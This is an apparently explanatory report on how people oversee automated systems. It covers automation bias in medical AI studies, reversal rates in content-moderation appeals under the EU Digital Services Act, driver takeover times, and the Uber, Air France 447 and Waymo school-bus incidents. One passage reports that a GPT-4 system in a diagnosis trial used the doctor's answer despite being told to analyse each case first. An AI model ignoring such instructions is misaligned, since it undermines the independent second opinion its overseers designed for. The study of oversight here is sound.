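*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* reports that in earlier research, people who had to consider why a suggestion might be wrong relied on bad suggestions less than people who got an ordinary explanation. The most effective methods often frustrated users most. *AI Watchdog* (2026), summarising the same field, also finds that this kind of cognitive forcing reduces automation bias more reliably than explanations do when people make one-off decisions. But it cites a study in which three kinds of forcing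 failed among 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, especially among those who don't much enjoy effortful thinking.

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 70 doctors diagnosed difficult written cases with a version of GPT-4 that compared its assessment with theirs. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75% before seeing it and 82% afterwards, which was not significantly different from the first group's score. The trial shows that people can benefit from good advice in either order. It provides little evidence about whether they would catch bad advice, because the AI scored at least as well on these cases as the doctors who used it.

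The AI in the trial also seemed to anchor on the doctor's answer. The researchers had told it to analyse each case before considering that answer, but the transcripts suggested that it used the answer anyway. An organisation that wants two separate opinions therefore also has to hide the person's answer from the machine.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, tested a stricter separation. A person and the AI answer without seeing each other's answers. If they agree, that answer stands; otherwise a second person decides, also without seeing the AI's answer. The researchers simulated this with ten existing datasets, including skin cancer, colonoscopy and fake news, and compared it with the usual arrangement of giving a person the AI's advice. The separate method was more accurate in all ten, and by 4.45 percentage points in the pooled data. It needed the second person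 in 22% to 49% of cases.

The gain came from cases where the AI was right. People who had already answered and then saw correct advice that contradicted them switched only 34% of the time. They kept a correct answer against wrong advice 80% of the time, much more often than the heart-sound participants did. The figures below, derived from the paper's estimates, show the change in accuracy compared with a person working alone.

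| | When the AI is right | When the AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person receives the AI's advice | +5.5 points | −5.3 points |
| Separate answers, second person breaks ties | +15.9 points | −17.2 points |

At these rates, either arrangement beats an unassisted person only if the AI is right in about half the cases or more. The AI was right in 77% of cases here, but these were ordinary cases. An AI's accuracy may be much lower on the cases it escalates, and it was below half on Xu and colleagues' hard questions. An arrangement that works well across a whole workload may therefore add little, or do harm, on escalated cases.

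### Radiologists who gave the AI too little weight

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to contradict the work on automation bias. In the study, 227 professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays with or without an AI's predictions, and with or without the patient's clinical history. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved their estimates towards it but didn't make them more accurate on average, whereas seeing the clinical history, which the AI didn't have, did.

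The average hid two opposite effects. The predictions helped when the AI was confident that a disease was absent and did harm when it was uncertain. To explain this, the researchers compared each radiologist's estimates with those of an ideal reasoner, using a formula for how people combine two pieces of evidence:

log(final odds) = α · log(likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction) + β · log(odds from the radiologist's own reading)

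The odds are the probability that the disease is present divided by the probability that it is absent. The likelihood ratio is how many times more common the AI's prediction is among patients with the disease than among those without it. An ideal reasoner gives full weight to both the AI's prediction (α = 1) and their own reading (β = 1), and adjusts the likelihood ratio for what they already know. In the best-fitting model, α was 0.26 and β was 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own reading. The paper calls this automation neglect.

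Underweighting alone can't explain the harm, because someone who underweights good evidence still adjusts their judgment in the right direction, which is better than not adjusting it. The readers' second mistake was to treat the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray.

Suppose a radiologist sees a shadow and puts the chance of disease at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. The AI then makes a prediction with a likelihood ratio of 4. If the prediction were independent evidence, the odds would become even and the probability 50%. With the estimated weights, the radiologist arrives at about 30%, which looks cautious by comparison. But if the AI was responding to the same shadow, its prediction adds nothing, and the right answer is still 20% because the radiologist has counted the shadow twice to reach 30%.

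The error can reverse the direction of the adjustment. A moderately high AI prediction should lower the radiologist's estimate of the chance of disease if their own reading would lead one to expect an even higher prediction, although by itself it seems to raise the chance. In 22.5% of the assessments, the AI's prediction taken alone suggested an adjustment in the wrong direction.

Agarwal and colleagues then calculated whether each case should go to the AI, to a radiologist alone or to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. When the AI was confident, its predictions helped the radiologists but didn't make them faster, and the AI alone did better still. When the AI was uncertain, the radiologists did better without it. Combining the two is therefore the best choice in few cases. Even if a missed diagnosis is treated as extremely harmful, the best assignment for one common finding has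 radiologists handle 51% of cases, most of them without the AI's prediction. If radiologists were ideal reasoners, it would be best to show them the prediction far more often, so better training might change the result.

This assignment is a calculation, and as with CoDoC, radiologists might read cases differently if they knew the AI had passed them on. The AI was a research program from 2019 that could process only images, and the "correct" diagnosis was the averaged opinion of five specialists. The researchers doubt that the conclusion automatically applies to generative AI, which can give reasons and answer questions.

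The findings on over-reliance and under-reliance are compatible, because Dratsch and colleagues measured what happens when advice is wrong, while Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight people give to advice overall. Someone who usually gives an AI too little weight can still accept a wrong answer from it, particularly if the answer seems to confirm something they have already half noticed. The form of the advice may also matter, since the mammogram readers saw a definite category after a run of correct ones, while the chest radiologists saw probabilities.

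### The same wrong mark from a colleague or an AI

If any earlier answer causes anchoring, replacing the AI with a human colleague wouldn't remove it. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) separated the effect of seeing an answer from the effect of being told that an AI gave it. In the experiment, 1,339 Greek teachers saw a student's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10. Some were told that a colleague had given the mark, and others that an AI had. A list beside the exercise showed which of its five answers were correct. The fair mark was 8 for some teachers, which made the 5 too harsh, and 2 for others, which made it too lenient. The teachers then gave their own mark.

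With the harsh mark, the teachers ended up 1.4 points from the fair mark on average if they believed the harsh mark came from a colleague and 1.6 points if they believed it came from an AI. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the researchers put the gap at 0.3 points, or 22%. With the lenient mark, the label made no significant difference.

The AI label therefore made one kind of error slightly harder to correct. The larger problem is that teachers left so much of the error in place under either label, even though they had a list of the right answers. Every group saw a suggested mark, so the experiment can't show how much of this was anchoring and how much was ordinary leniency or carelessness. The experiment was also a survey about an imaginary student.

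The effect of the label was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology, though the differences between groups were uncertain. An organisation's most technically confident staff may therefore not make the best reviewers. Goulas and colleagues think teachers accepted harsh AI marks because harshness made the AI seem competent. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the study's ratings, in which teachers considered the AI less able than a colleague whether it was harsh or lenient.

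### What to show a reviewer, and when

The reviewer should first get the case, with any information the AI lacked. Clinical history improved the radiologists' estimates, but the AI's predictions did not. If the AI escalated the case because it was uncertain, the safest default is to leave its answer out. The evidence for this is strongest when reviewers are experts who can settle the case alone. When they can't, as with the participants given questions written for people with doctorates, hiding the answer only shows that they lack the knowledge, and the organisation needs different reviewers.

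Where reviewers do need the AI's answer, they should record their own answer first. The experiments don't show that this reliably improves the final decision, but it gives the organisation a record of two separate opinions, which can reveal a failing machine even when no reviewer notices. Suppose reviewers are right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question and their errors are unrelated to the machine's. If the machine is right 90% of the time, they will disagree with it in 26% of cases. If its accuracy falls to 50%, disagreement will rise to 50% of cases. Schlicker and colleagues similarly argue that hospitals and developers are better placed than a busy doctor to detect a malfunction.

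When the first reviewer and the AI disagree, the case should not simply go back to that reviewer with the AI's answer attached, because people may then defend a wrong answer or abandon a right one. For serious decisions, a second person can settle the disagreement without knowing which answer came from the AI. This takes more work, but only on the disputed cases.

Explanations are most useful when they make an answer quick to check. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only if checking the answer took less effort than doing the task. Heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced the AI, may meet that condition. In the study that AuntMinnieEurope describes, they cut the rate at which radiologists followed wrong ratings from about 35% to about 17%, although the heatmap session came last and practice may have contributed.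 Probabilities alone are less promising. In an interview with RSNA, the radiology society, Thomas Dratsch recommended showing them, but the chest radiologists had them and still misused the uncertain ones. Training also has limits. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a trial in which wrong advice misled doctors who had been taught how AI works.

None of this applies neatly to AI agents that ask for permission, because the machine's answer is a proposed command, which the reviewer has to see in order to judge. But the software can first ask the reviewer what the task requires, then show the command and what it would change, and finally show the agent's argument for it.

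## What content moderation appeals show about second reviews

Social media companies publish figures on second reviews that cover tens of millions of cases, far more than any study of doctors or judges. They usually report the reversal rate, the share of appealed decisions that a second review changes. In the European Union it is about 30% for appeals to the platforms themselves, and higher for appeals to outside bodies. These rates don't measure how often reviewers are wrong, because perfect reviewers and reviewers who decide by coin toss can produce almost the same reversal rate.

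### From a removed post to an outside dispute body

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives users two ways to contest a moderation decision without going to court:

1. Software or a moderator removes a post, or decides to leave up a post that someone has reported. The platform informs the person affected.
2. That person can complain to the platform, which has to review its decision. Article 20 of the Act requires qualified staff to supervise these reviews and forbids platforms to rely on software alone.
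3. The person can also go to a certified dispute body that is independent of the platform. This is usually free for users, because the platforms bear the costs. The body's decisions aren't binding, but platforms must engage with them in good faith.

People make few of the first decisions overall, but many of the difficult ones. Facebook removed 23.8 million posts and other items in the EU from January to June 2025, according to Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025). Software made 81% of those removals, including 99% of those for spam, 49% of those for hateful conduct and 11% of those for violence and incitement.

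It is harder to tell how closely people look at complaints. A person can supervise a review process without reading every case. On Facebook and Instagram, the median complaint took 0.9 hours to decide, including waiting time. The German organisation HateAid, which supports victims of online abuse, tested five platforms for *Recht ohne Reichweite* ("Rights without reach"). X decided 88% of HateAid's complaints in under an hour, and HateAid suspects that X and TikTok used automation widely without labelling it.

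The official records don't settle the matter. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) found that X had marked nearly all its decisions in the EU's public database as made without automation, although it made them almost instantly. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automation in their reports but marked none of their decisions in the database as fully automated.

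### How often platforms reverse themselves

According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users have appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own procedures since the Digital Services Act began to apply, and the platforms have reversed 30% of them. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Maynard's blog post compiling the platforms' filings for the second half of 2025, gives a higher reversal rate of 39.1% across 45.3 million decided complaints. TikTok reversed 46.2%, YouTube 9.6% and the online shop SHEIN 93.5%. Google Search received 17.8 million complaints but disclosed no outcomes.

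Meta's figures for Facebook show why the reversal rate is an unreliable measure of error, although Maynard calls it the closest thing the Act provides to a "self-graded error rate".

| Reason for removal | Removed | Complaints | Restored after a complaint | Reversal rate | Restored, as a share of removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 1,577,212 | 41,393 | 38,730 | 94% | 2.5% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2,884,181 | 396,344 | 218,366 | 55% | 7.6% |
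| Hateful conduct | 923,388 | 197,216 | 22,804 | 12% | 2.5% |

The reversal rate for cybersecurity is about eight times the rate for hateful conduct, yet Facebook restored the same share of what it had removed. The difference lies in who complained. Users contested fewer than 3% of the cybersecurity removals and 21% of the hateful conduct removals. (The last two columns are approximate, because some complaints and restorations concern posts that Facebook removed before the period began.)

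Meta also publishes an "automation overturn rate", the share of automated actions it later reverses, which was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram together. Meta calls this only a rough indicator of accuracy, because "not all restores are errors and not all errors are restored". A platform can restore a post that its software removed correctly, and a mistake can stay in place because the user gives up on appealing.

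The reversal rate also depends on what counts as an appeal. Automattic, which owns Tumblr, counted 153 appeals in *Appeals by Reporters*, but 144 were invalid because they did not contest an earlier decision. One of the other nine succeeded, so the reversal rate is 11% of valid appeals or less than 1% of all appeals.

### Why a coin flip can match a good reviewer

Suppose a platform makes 1,000 decisions and gets 100 of them wrong. Users appeal 40% of the wrong decisions and 5% of the right ones, so reviewers receive 40 justified appeals and 45 unjustified ones. They reverse 80% of the wrong decisions they review (32) and 15% of the right ones (about 7). The reversal rate is therefore 39 out of 85, or about 46%.

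Other reviewers could have received the same 85 appeals:

| Reviewers | Reversal rate | Accuracy on the appeals | Wrong decisions left in all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 47% | 100% | 60 |
| Fairly good | 46% | 83% | 75 |
| Tossing a coin | 50% | 50% | about 102 |

No one could have told from the reversal rate that the platform's original error rate was 10% in every row, or identified the reviewers who decided by coin toss. Those reviewers left slightly more mistakes than there were before the appeals.

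The algebra shows where the information goes missing. Let p be the share of appealed decisions that were wrong, h the reviewers' hit rate (80% for the fairly good ones) and f their false alarm rate (15%). Then

reversal rate = p · h + (1 − p) · f

A wrongful reversal raises the reversal rate but lowers fallback accuracy, because the accuracy formula has (1 − f) where the reversal rate formula has f. The reversal rate also depends on three unknowns, and platforms publish only the rate.

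The reversal rate can change even when the moderators and reviewers don't. If the platform made appealing easier, and users contested 20% of the right decisions instead of 5%, the same reviewers would get 220 appeals and reverse 59. The rate would fall from 46% to 27%, though they would correct the same number of mistakes. YouTube's low rate may partly reflect weak appeals, since by Maynard's count it issued 1.5 million suspensions for manifestly unfounded complaints in six months. Obstacles to appealing can raise the rate if only the most aggrieved users persist. Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA* describes the Commission's provisional view that Meta's procedure for challenging decisions does not comply with the Act.

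TikTok reported that 97.6% of its automated enforcement decisions in the second half of 2025 were confirmed as correct, according to Social Media Today, yet it reversed its decision in 46.2% of complaints. These figures could both be accurate, but if the complaints concerned the same kind of decision and the reviewers made no mistakes, users would have to be about 35 times as likely to appeal a wrong decision as a right one, which is a strong assumption. Other possible explanations are that reviewers reversed many correct decisions, that the 97.6% figure is too high, or that the two figures cover different decisions.

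### Outside bodies and default decisions

An independent body ought to provide a better check, since it has no earlier decision of its own to defend. Appeals Centre Europe checks whether platforms followed their own policies. According to its *Transparency Report* for April 2025 to March 2026, its staff overturned the platform's decision in 1,714 (59%) of the 2,907 cases where they could see the content.

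In another 7,378 cases the platform did not supply the content, so the centre decided for the user by default. These default decisions are evidence of the platforms' cooperation, not their judgement. Adding them to the reviewed cases would raise the overturn rate from 59% to 88%.

Default decisions probably explain much of the difference between published figures. Maynard found that 85.5% of the 7,770 outside disputes decided in the second half of 2025 went against the platform. He suggests that the cases that reach this stage may be stronger, or that platforms may judge themselves too generously. Default decisions are a third explanation.

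User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, has the same problem. In *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, Eder, Russo and colleagues report that it found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of all concluded cases but 72.1% of those that received a substantive legal review. When User Rights needed to see restricted content to decide a dispute, it ruled without the necessary information 66% of the time, nearly always for the complainant. Two of the article's writers work for User Rights.

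Even the figures for fully reviewed cases depend on who brings the cases. Three campaign groups brought more than a third of the cases that Appeals Centre Europe reviewed, and all of the groups' cases were about hate speech that platforms had left up. The centre overturned 68% of the platforms' decisions in those cases, but groups that choose examples to expose a platform's failures will naturally choose clear ones.

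| Appeals Centre Europe, after seeing the content | Platform overturned |
|---|---|
| Content left up | 63% |
| Content removed | 52% |
| Account suspended (fewer than 150 cases) | 35% |

In the first half of 2025, about 10% of complaints about content left up on Facebook led to its removal. Appeals Centre Europe overturned 55% of the Facebook decisions to leave content up that it reviewed. The outside reviewers might be more accurate or stricter, or they might be looking at stronger cases. Separating these explanations would require giving both sets of reviewers the same posts.

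A correct decision also has no effect if the platform ignores it. User Rights measures how often a platform treats the content as the body recommended, including cases where the body agreed with the platform. The overall figure was 64.9%, but it was close to 90% for TikTok and about 13% for Meta's platforms. Appeals Centre Europe sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on the campaign groups' cases and knows of only a handful that they carried out, so for many of these users the reviewer's lack of authority is a bigger problem than its mistakes.

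### The missing error rate for moderators

Platforms could measure their moderators directly. Meta says it regularly audits random samples of decisions by its software and its reviewers. However, the automation overturn rate covers only the software, and platforms likewise report the accuracy of their automated systems in the EU's new reporting templates.

A published accuracy rate for moderators might hide many missed violations, as it does in those automated figures. Trujillo and colleagues list Facebook's accuracy as 100%, to the nearest hundredth of a percent, and its recall, or hit rate, as 52%, so the software missed almost half of the violations. For users' videos and comments, YouTube reported 98.9% accuracy and 0.15% recall. Accuracy can be high when recall is low because violations are rare.

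Meta's low figure for wrongful removals has a similar weakness. Its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts them at less than 0.1% of the content on Facebook and Instagram, but that content includes everything people posted, hundreds of billions of items in a quarter, most of which nobody considered removing. Even a rate well under 0.1% could mean many millions of wrongful removals, and the figure doesn't separate moderators' mistakes from the software's.

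HateAid's test comes closer to measuring a hit rate because lawyers assessed the posts before HateAid reported them. Between April 2024 and July 2025, the lawyers selected 301 posts that they considered very likely illegal under German law, and a second person checked each assessment. HateAid reported the posts and complained when a platform left one up. Platforms removed 44% after the first report in 2024 and 47% in 2025. The complaints succeeded in 24% of cases in 2024 but only 7.2% in 2025. If the lawyers were right, the second reviews missed most of the illegal posts that reached them.

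The test covered only 134 complaints, and HateAid, which campaigns for stricter enforcement, acknowledges that its results are not representative. The posts that reached a second review had already been left up after a first one, so the selection effect may again have made them harder to judge than average. The test included no lawful posts, so a reviewer who removed everything would have scored 100%.

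### Rules on which competent reviewers disagree

The argument so far has assumed that each post has a right answer, but researchers who ask several people to judge the same posts often find only moderate agreement. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), annotators sorting posts for hate speech reached a kappa of 0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025) examined Arabic posts that Facebook had censored during the Palestine-Israel conflict. Annotators agreed more when they applied Facebook's written rules (0.52) than when they gave their personal opinion (0.37). Professional moderators, who have more training and practice, might agree more often than these annotators.

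With a kappa of 0.5, moderators would reverse many of each other's decisions. Suppose two moderators each judge that half of a set of posts break the rules. They would agree on half the posts by chance, so a kappa of 0.5 means they agree on 75%. If each reviewed the other's posts without seeing the original decisions, they would reverse 25% of them, even though neither is the better moderator. If every post had a right answer and their mistakes were unrelated, each would be right about 85% of the time.

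Moderators on the discussion site Reddit disagree in their ordinary work as well. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) analysed 4.3 million moderation actions from 24 communities, most of them political or controversial. About 13.5% of the actions were in disputed cases, where at least two moderators (human or automated) made opposite decisions. Disputes were more common over trolling and "brigading", where outsiders flood a discussion, than over spam and formatting rules, because judging the first two requires moderators to guess what someone intended.

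That figure probably understates disagreement, since moderators who would have decided differently may never have looked at the case. Many of the disputes began when a bot removed a comment and a person restored it. The paper's counts of bot involvement are hard to reconcile. One count has bots involved in 46% of the disputed actions, while another has them making the first decision in over 87% of disputes.

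Moderators who reversed a colleague's decision had, on average, been moderating for 51 days longer than that colleague. Alipour and colleagues interpret this as experts correcting less experienced moderators, but it could equally be deference to rank. They define the last decision in each case as the correct one. Any organisation that scores its first reviewers against its senior staff makes the same assumption.

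Two reviewers can also disagree because they apply different standards. HateAid took only two cases to Appeals Centre Europe, because the centre checks posts against platform policies and HateAid wanted a ruling on the law. A post can be illegal and still comply with a platform's policies, so one body can uphold the platform's decision and another can overturn it without either making a mistake.

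Policy changes complicate comparisons over time. HateAid notes that Meta relaxed its rules on some political and religious content in January 2025, and the success rate of HateAid's complaints to Facebook fell from 37.5% to 6%. The new policy may have influenced reviewers even though the law was the same. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the success rate of complaints to TikTok also fell, from 19% to zero.

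For rules like these, an organisation has to decide what counts as correct before it scores anyone. It should also report disagreement separately from clear mistakes, since training can reduce mistakes but may do little about disagreement.

### When a company decides not to tell the police

Appeals test only the decisions that someone knows about and wants to change. If reviewers decide to take a dangerous case no further, the people at risk usually never hear of the decision, so they can't appeal it.

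In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged the ChatGPT account of a person who, police say, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that the company banned the account without referring its user to the police. OpenAI considered a referral but concluded that the case did not meet its threshold of an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, according to The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago*. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that about a dozen employees discussed telling the police before management decided against it.

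Bond (2026) reports in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* that after the ban the person opened a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the shooting. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has apologised for not alerting the police.

The parties dispute who made the decision and why. The lawsuits allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat and recommended contacting the police, but the public relations team overruled them. OpenAI denies this and says that public relations played no part. The chat logs are important evidence, but British Columbia's attorney general said that OpenAI had refused to share them with the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). OpenAI has lost a bid to keep them secret, according to Global News (*OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT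 logs secret*).

We can't calculate a hit rate from a single case, even one with such terrible consequences. We would need to know how many similar accounts OpenAI's staff reviewed, how many they referred to the police, and what the users went on to do. The warning signs may also look clearer in hindsight than they did in June 2025.

If the lawsuits are right, the investigators recognised the danger but lacked the authority to act on it, and they would have passed a test of their judgement. If OpenAI is right, its staff either misjudged the risk or correctly applied a threshold that was too high for this case. Better reviewers might have avoided a misjudgement, but if the threshold was too high, only a different rule would have helped.

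## Whether a person can take over control in time

A moderator can usually take another minute to judge a post, but a driver who gets the controls back at 70 miles per hour can't wait that long. In simulators, most drivers respond to a request to take over within a few seconds, but some take more than 20, and a driver who responds quickly may not understand the situation. Companies that run driverless cars try not to depend on a fast response. Their cars can stop by themselves if nobody helps, which protects people when a helper is slow but not when the helper gives the wrong answer.

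### The steps of a takeover

A driver who is reading when the car requests a takeover has to:

1. notice the request
2. look at the road
3. understand the situation, such as a stopped lorry ahead and another car alongside
4. decide what to do
5. get their hands and feet to the controls, and steer or brake
6. regain stable control

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) defines takeover time as the time from the request to the driver's first action, such as braking, steering or pressing a button. If there was no request, it is measured from the event that made a takeover necessary. This measure leaves out the sixth step. It also doesn't show whether the driver completed the third step, because people can grab the wheel before they know why they need to.

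Takeover quality is how well the person drives after taking control. Researchers judge it by how hard the driver brakes, how far the car strays from its lane and how close it comes to hitting something. Zhang and colleagues cite a summary of eleven studies in which drivers who had more time before the hazard took over more slowly but drove better afterwards. A short takeover time may therefore mean that the driver was either alert or rushed.

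### How long drivers take

Most early experiments put drivers in emergencies. *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) reviewed 25 such studies and then reported an experiment without any urgency. In the review, the average takeover time was 2.96 seconds, and the results for different experimental conditions ranged from 1.14 to 15 seconds. Drivers took longer when they had more notice, averaging 1.14 seconds with three seconds' notice and 3.04 seconds with seven.

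In the experiment, 26 people drove a simulator at 70 miles per hour and either watched the automated system or read a newspaper. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control, according to Eureka, an engineering magazine. Reading made their responses slower and more varied. The slowest drivers could perhaps have responded much sooner, since nothing was about to go wrong, but a car's designers can't assume every driver will recognise an urgent request as urgent. The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) recommends designing for the whole range of times instead of the average.

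Zhang and colleagues' meta-analysis is much larger, with 520 average times from 129 studies. Averages differ widely between experiments. In one, drivers who had to brake at a bright red stop sign took 0.87 seconds, while in another, drivers who saw a 60-second countdown took 19.8 seconds. The researchers compared conditions within each experiment, compared different experiments with each other, and then combined both comparisons in one statistical model. All three methods gave the same pattern:

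- Drivers were faster when the situation was urgent, when the request came as a sound or vibration, and when they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment.
- They were slower when they were holding a device, such as a phone, or doing something that required them to look away from the road.
- Age had no consistent effect.

Drivers do better after a previous takeover, but many will face their first real one without a rehearsal, which is a reason to be cautious about these averages. Almost all the studies also used simulators, where participants expect something to happen but are in no danger. Expecting an event may make them faster than ordinary drivers, and the lack of danger may make them less careful.

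Martens and Zhang caution in *Transition from automated to manual driving* (2020) that individuals may have been much slower than the averages, and that the meta-analysis did not cover takeover quality. A driver who never responds has no takeover time, so an average leaves that driver out. Researchers therefore need to report separately the share of drivers who never responded.

Crash reports can't be used on their own to calculate how often takeovers fail, because they leave out the takeovers that went well. Since 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles. *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)* (Espeland, 2026) presents statistics from these reports but makes no safety claims.

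### How many drivers need more than ten seconds

UN Regulation 157, on automated lane-keeping, requires the car to begin stopping by itself if the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, but no sooner than ten seconds after the request started. After a severe failure, the car may begin stopping at once. Ten seconds is more than three times the average response time in Eriksson and Stanton's review, so the margin looks generous.

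Whether it is generous depends on the slowest drivers. A few very slow responses pull the mean takeover time above the median, the time that half of drivers beat. In the 14 studies where Zhang and colleagues could compare the two, the mean was about 12% higher. We can use this gap to estimate how many drivers would be late, if we assume that takeover times follow a lognormal distribution, a common model for skewed data. The model has a spread parameter σ, and

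mean / median = exp(σ² / 2)

A ratio of 1.123 gives σ ≈ 0.48, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about half the mean. The share of drivers who take more than ten seconds is then

1 − Φ((ln 10 − ln median) / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Mean takeover time | Drivers who take over 10 seconds, per 1,000 | Time that the slowest 1% exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 3 | 8 seconds |
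| 4 seconds | 16 | 11 seconds |
| 6 seconds | 97 | 16 seconds |

Doubling the mean response time from three to six seconds leaves it well below the limit but makes late responses about 30 times as common. Distraction is therefore more dangerous than its effect on the mean suggests. These figures are only illustrative, because the ratio comes from a mixture of experiments and the true distribution may have more very slow drivers. They also exclude drivers who never respond. If one in 50 drivers is asleep or ill, every row rises by 20 per 1,000.

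If the driver doesn't take over in time, the car begins to stop, so a late response doesn't necessarily cause a crash. But at 130 kilometres per hour the car travels about 360 metres in ten seconds, unless it slows down while waiting for the driver, and it may stop in a motorway lane with traffic behind it.

If there is no such backup, a late response counts as a failure, and fallback accuracy becomes

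a_h = (share who respond in time) × (share of those who respond correctly)

Suppose 95% of the drivers who respond in time do the right thing. With a mean of six seconds, 90.3% respond in time, so fallback accuracy is 90.3% × 95%, or about 86%. A test with no time limit would not show this drop from 95% to 86%.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if the automated system failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in its 2019 accident report.

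| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds before impact | The software detects the woman. It goes on to classify her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. |
| 1.2 seconds before | The software calculates that a collision is imminent. It then waits one second before acting, a delay that Uber had added to prevent unnecessary braking. |
| 0.2 seconds before | The car sounds an alert and starts to slow down. |
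| 0.02 seconds before | The operator takes hold of the steering wheel. |
| 0.7 seconds after | The operator brakes. |

No one could have reacted to that alert in time. Even drivers who only had to brake for a bright red stop sign took 0.87 seconds on average, more than four times as long as the warning the operator got. Only an operator who watched the road continuously and acted without waiting for an alert could have helped. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, but this one had looked down towards a phone for most of the last six seconds.

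The NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause, but it also criticised Uber's safety culture. Uber relied on the operator's attention, yet managers rarely checked the recordings of what operators were doing. Uber had also removed two things that might have compensated for a lapse in attention. It had reduced the number of people in each car from two to one, and it had set up the car so that Volvo's own emergency braking was off whenever Uber's system was driving.

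### Air France 447

The operator in Tempe took control too late, but the pilot of Air France 447, the 2009 flight that Elish uses as an example of misplaced blame, took control almost immediately. According to the 2012 final report by the BEA, France's air accident investigation bureau, the pilot who was flying said "I have the controls" about one second after the autopilot disconnected, which is an excellent takeover time by the usual definition.

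The takeover failed at the third step, understanding. The pilot pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed from 35,000 feet to almost 38,000, lost speed and stalled. The crew never identified the stall, although they had far more time than any driver in the experiments. The false airspeed readings lasted only about a minute, and the aircraft hit the sea nearly four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

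The aircraft's warnings may have made the situation harder to understand. When the measured airspeed fell below 60 knots, the computers rejected the measurement as invalid and the stall warning stopped. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the measurement became valid and the warning started again, while raising the nose silenced it.

Bainbridge's argument fits this case because the automation handed over a rare problem that the crew had hardly practised. The BEA also found that other crews had experienced similar icing and kept control of their aircraft, so the accident shows how a takeover can fail, but not how often. A system that recorded only response time would have counted this takeover as a success.

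### A wrong answer about a school bus

Waymo's robotaxis have no driver to take over. When a car encounters an ambiguous scene, its software can send a question to a remote helper, which Waymo calls remote assistance. Waymo says helpers don't drive the cars or monitor them continuously, and the software can use or reject their advice. Because the software keeps control of the car while it waits, the helper is spared most of the time pressure but still has to answer correctly.

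NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, describes a case in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. A school bus had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped for it and sent a helper the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The helper, who was in Michigan, answered "No". The car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally. Nobody was hurt.

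The car was correctly waiting when it requested help. If the software would otherwise have kept waiting, the helper turned a correct decision into a wrong one. The false "No" allowed the car to drive past children, whereas a false "Yes" would have delayed an empty car by perhaps a minute. A designer could therefore require a second, separate answer to let the car move, but not to keep it stopped.

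The helper's mistake explains only part of a larger problem. In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles because cars that had stopped or were stopping for school buses sometimes drove on too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) attributes this to a software change that made cars move to avoid obstructing the bus or another priority vehicle. It doesn't mention helpers. Waymo had installed a fix in every affected car by 17 November, but the Austin case happened two months later. The NTSB has since added another case, from 25 March, according to Talk1370, an Austin radio station.

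On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety researcher Koopman expected the NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months.

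### What companies disclose about remote helpers

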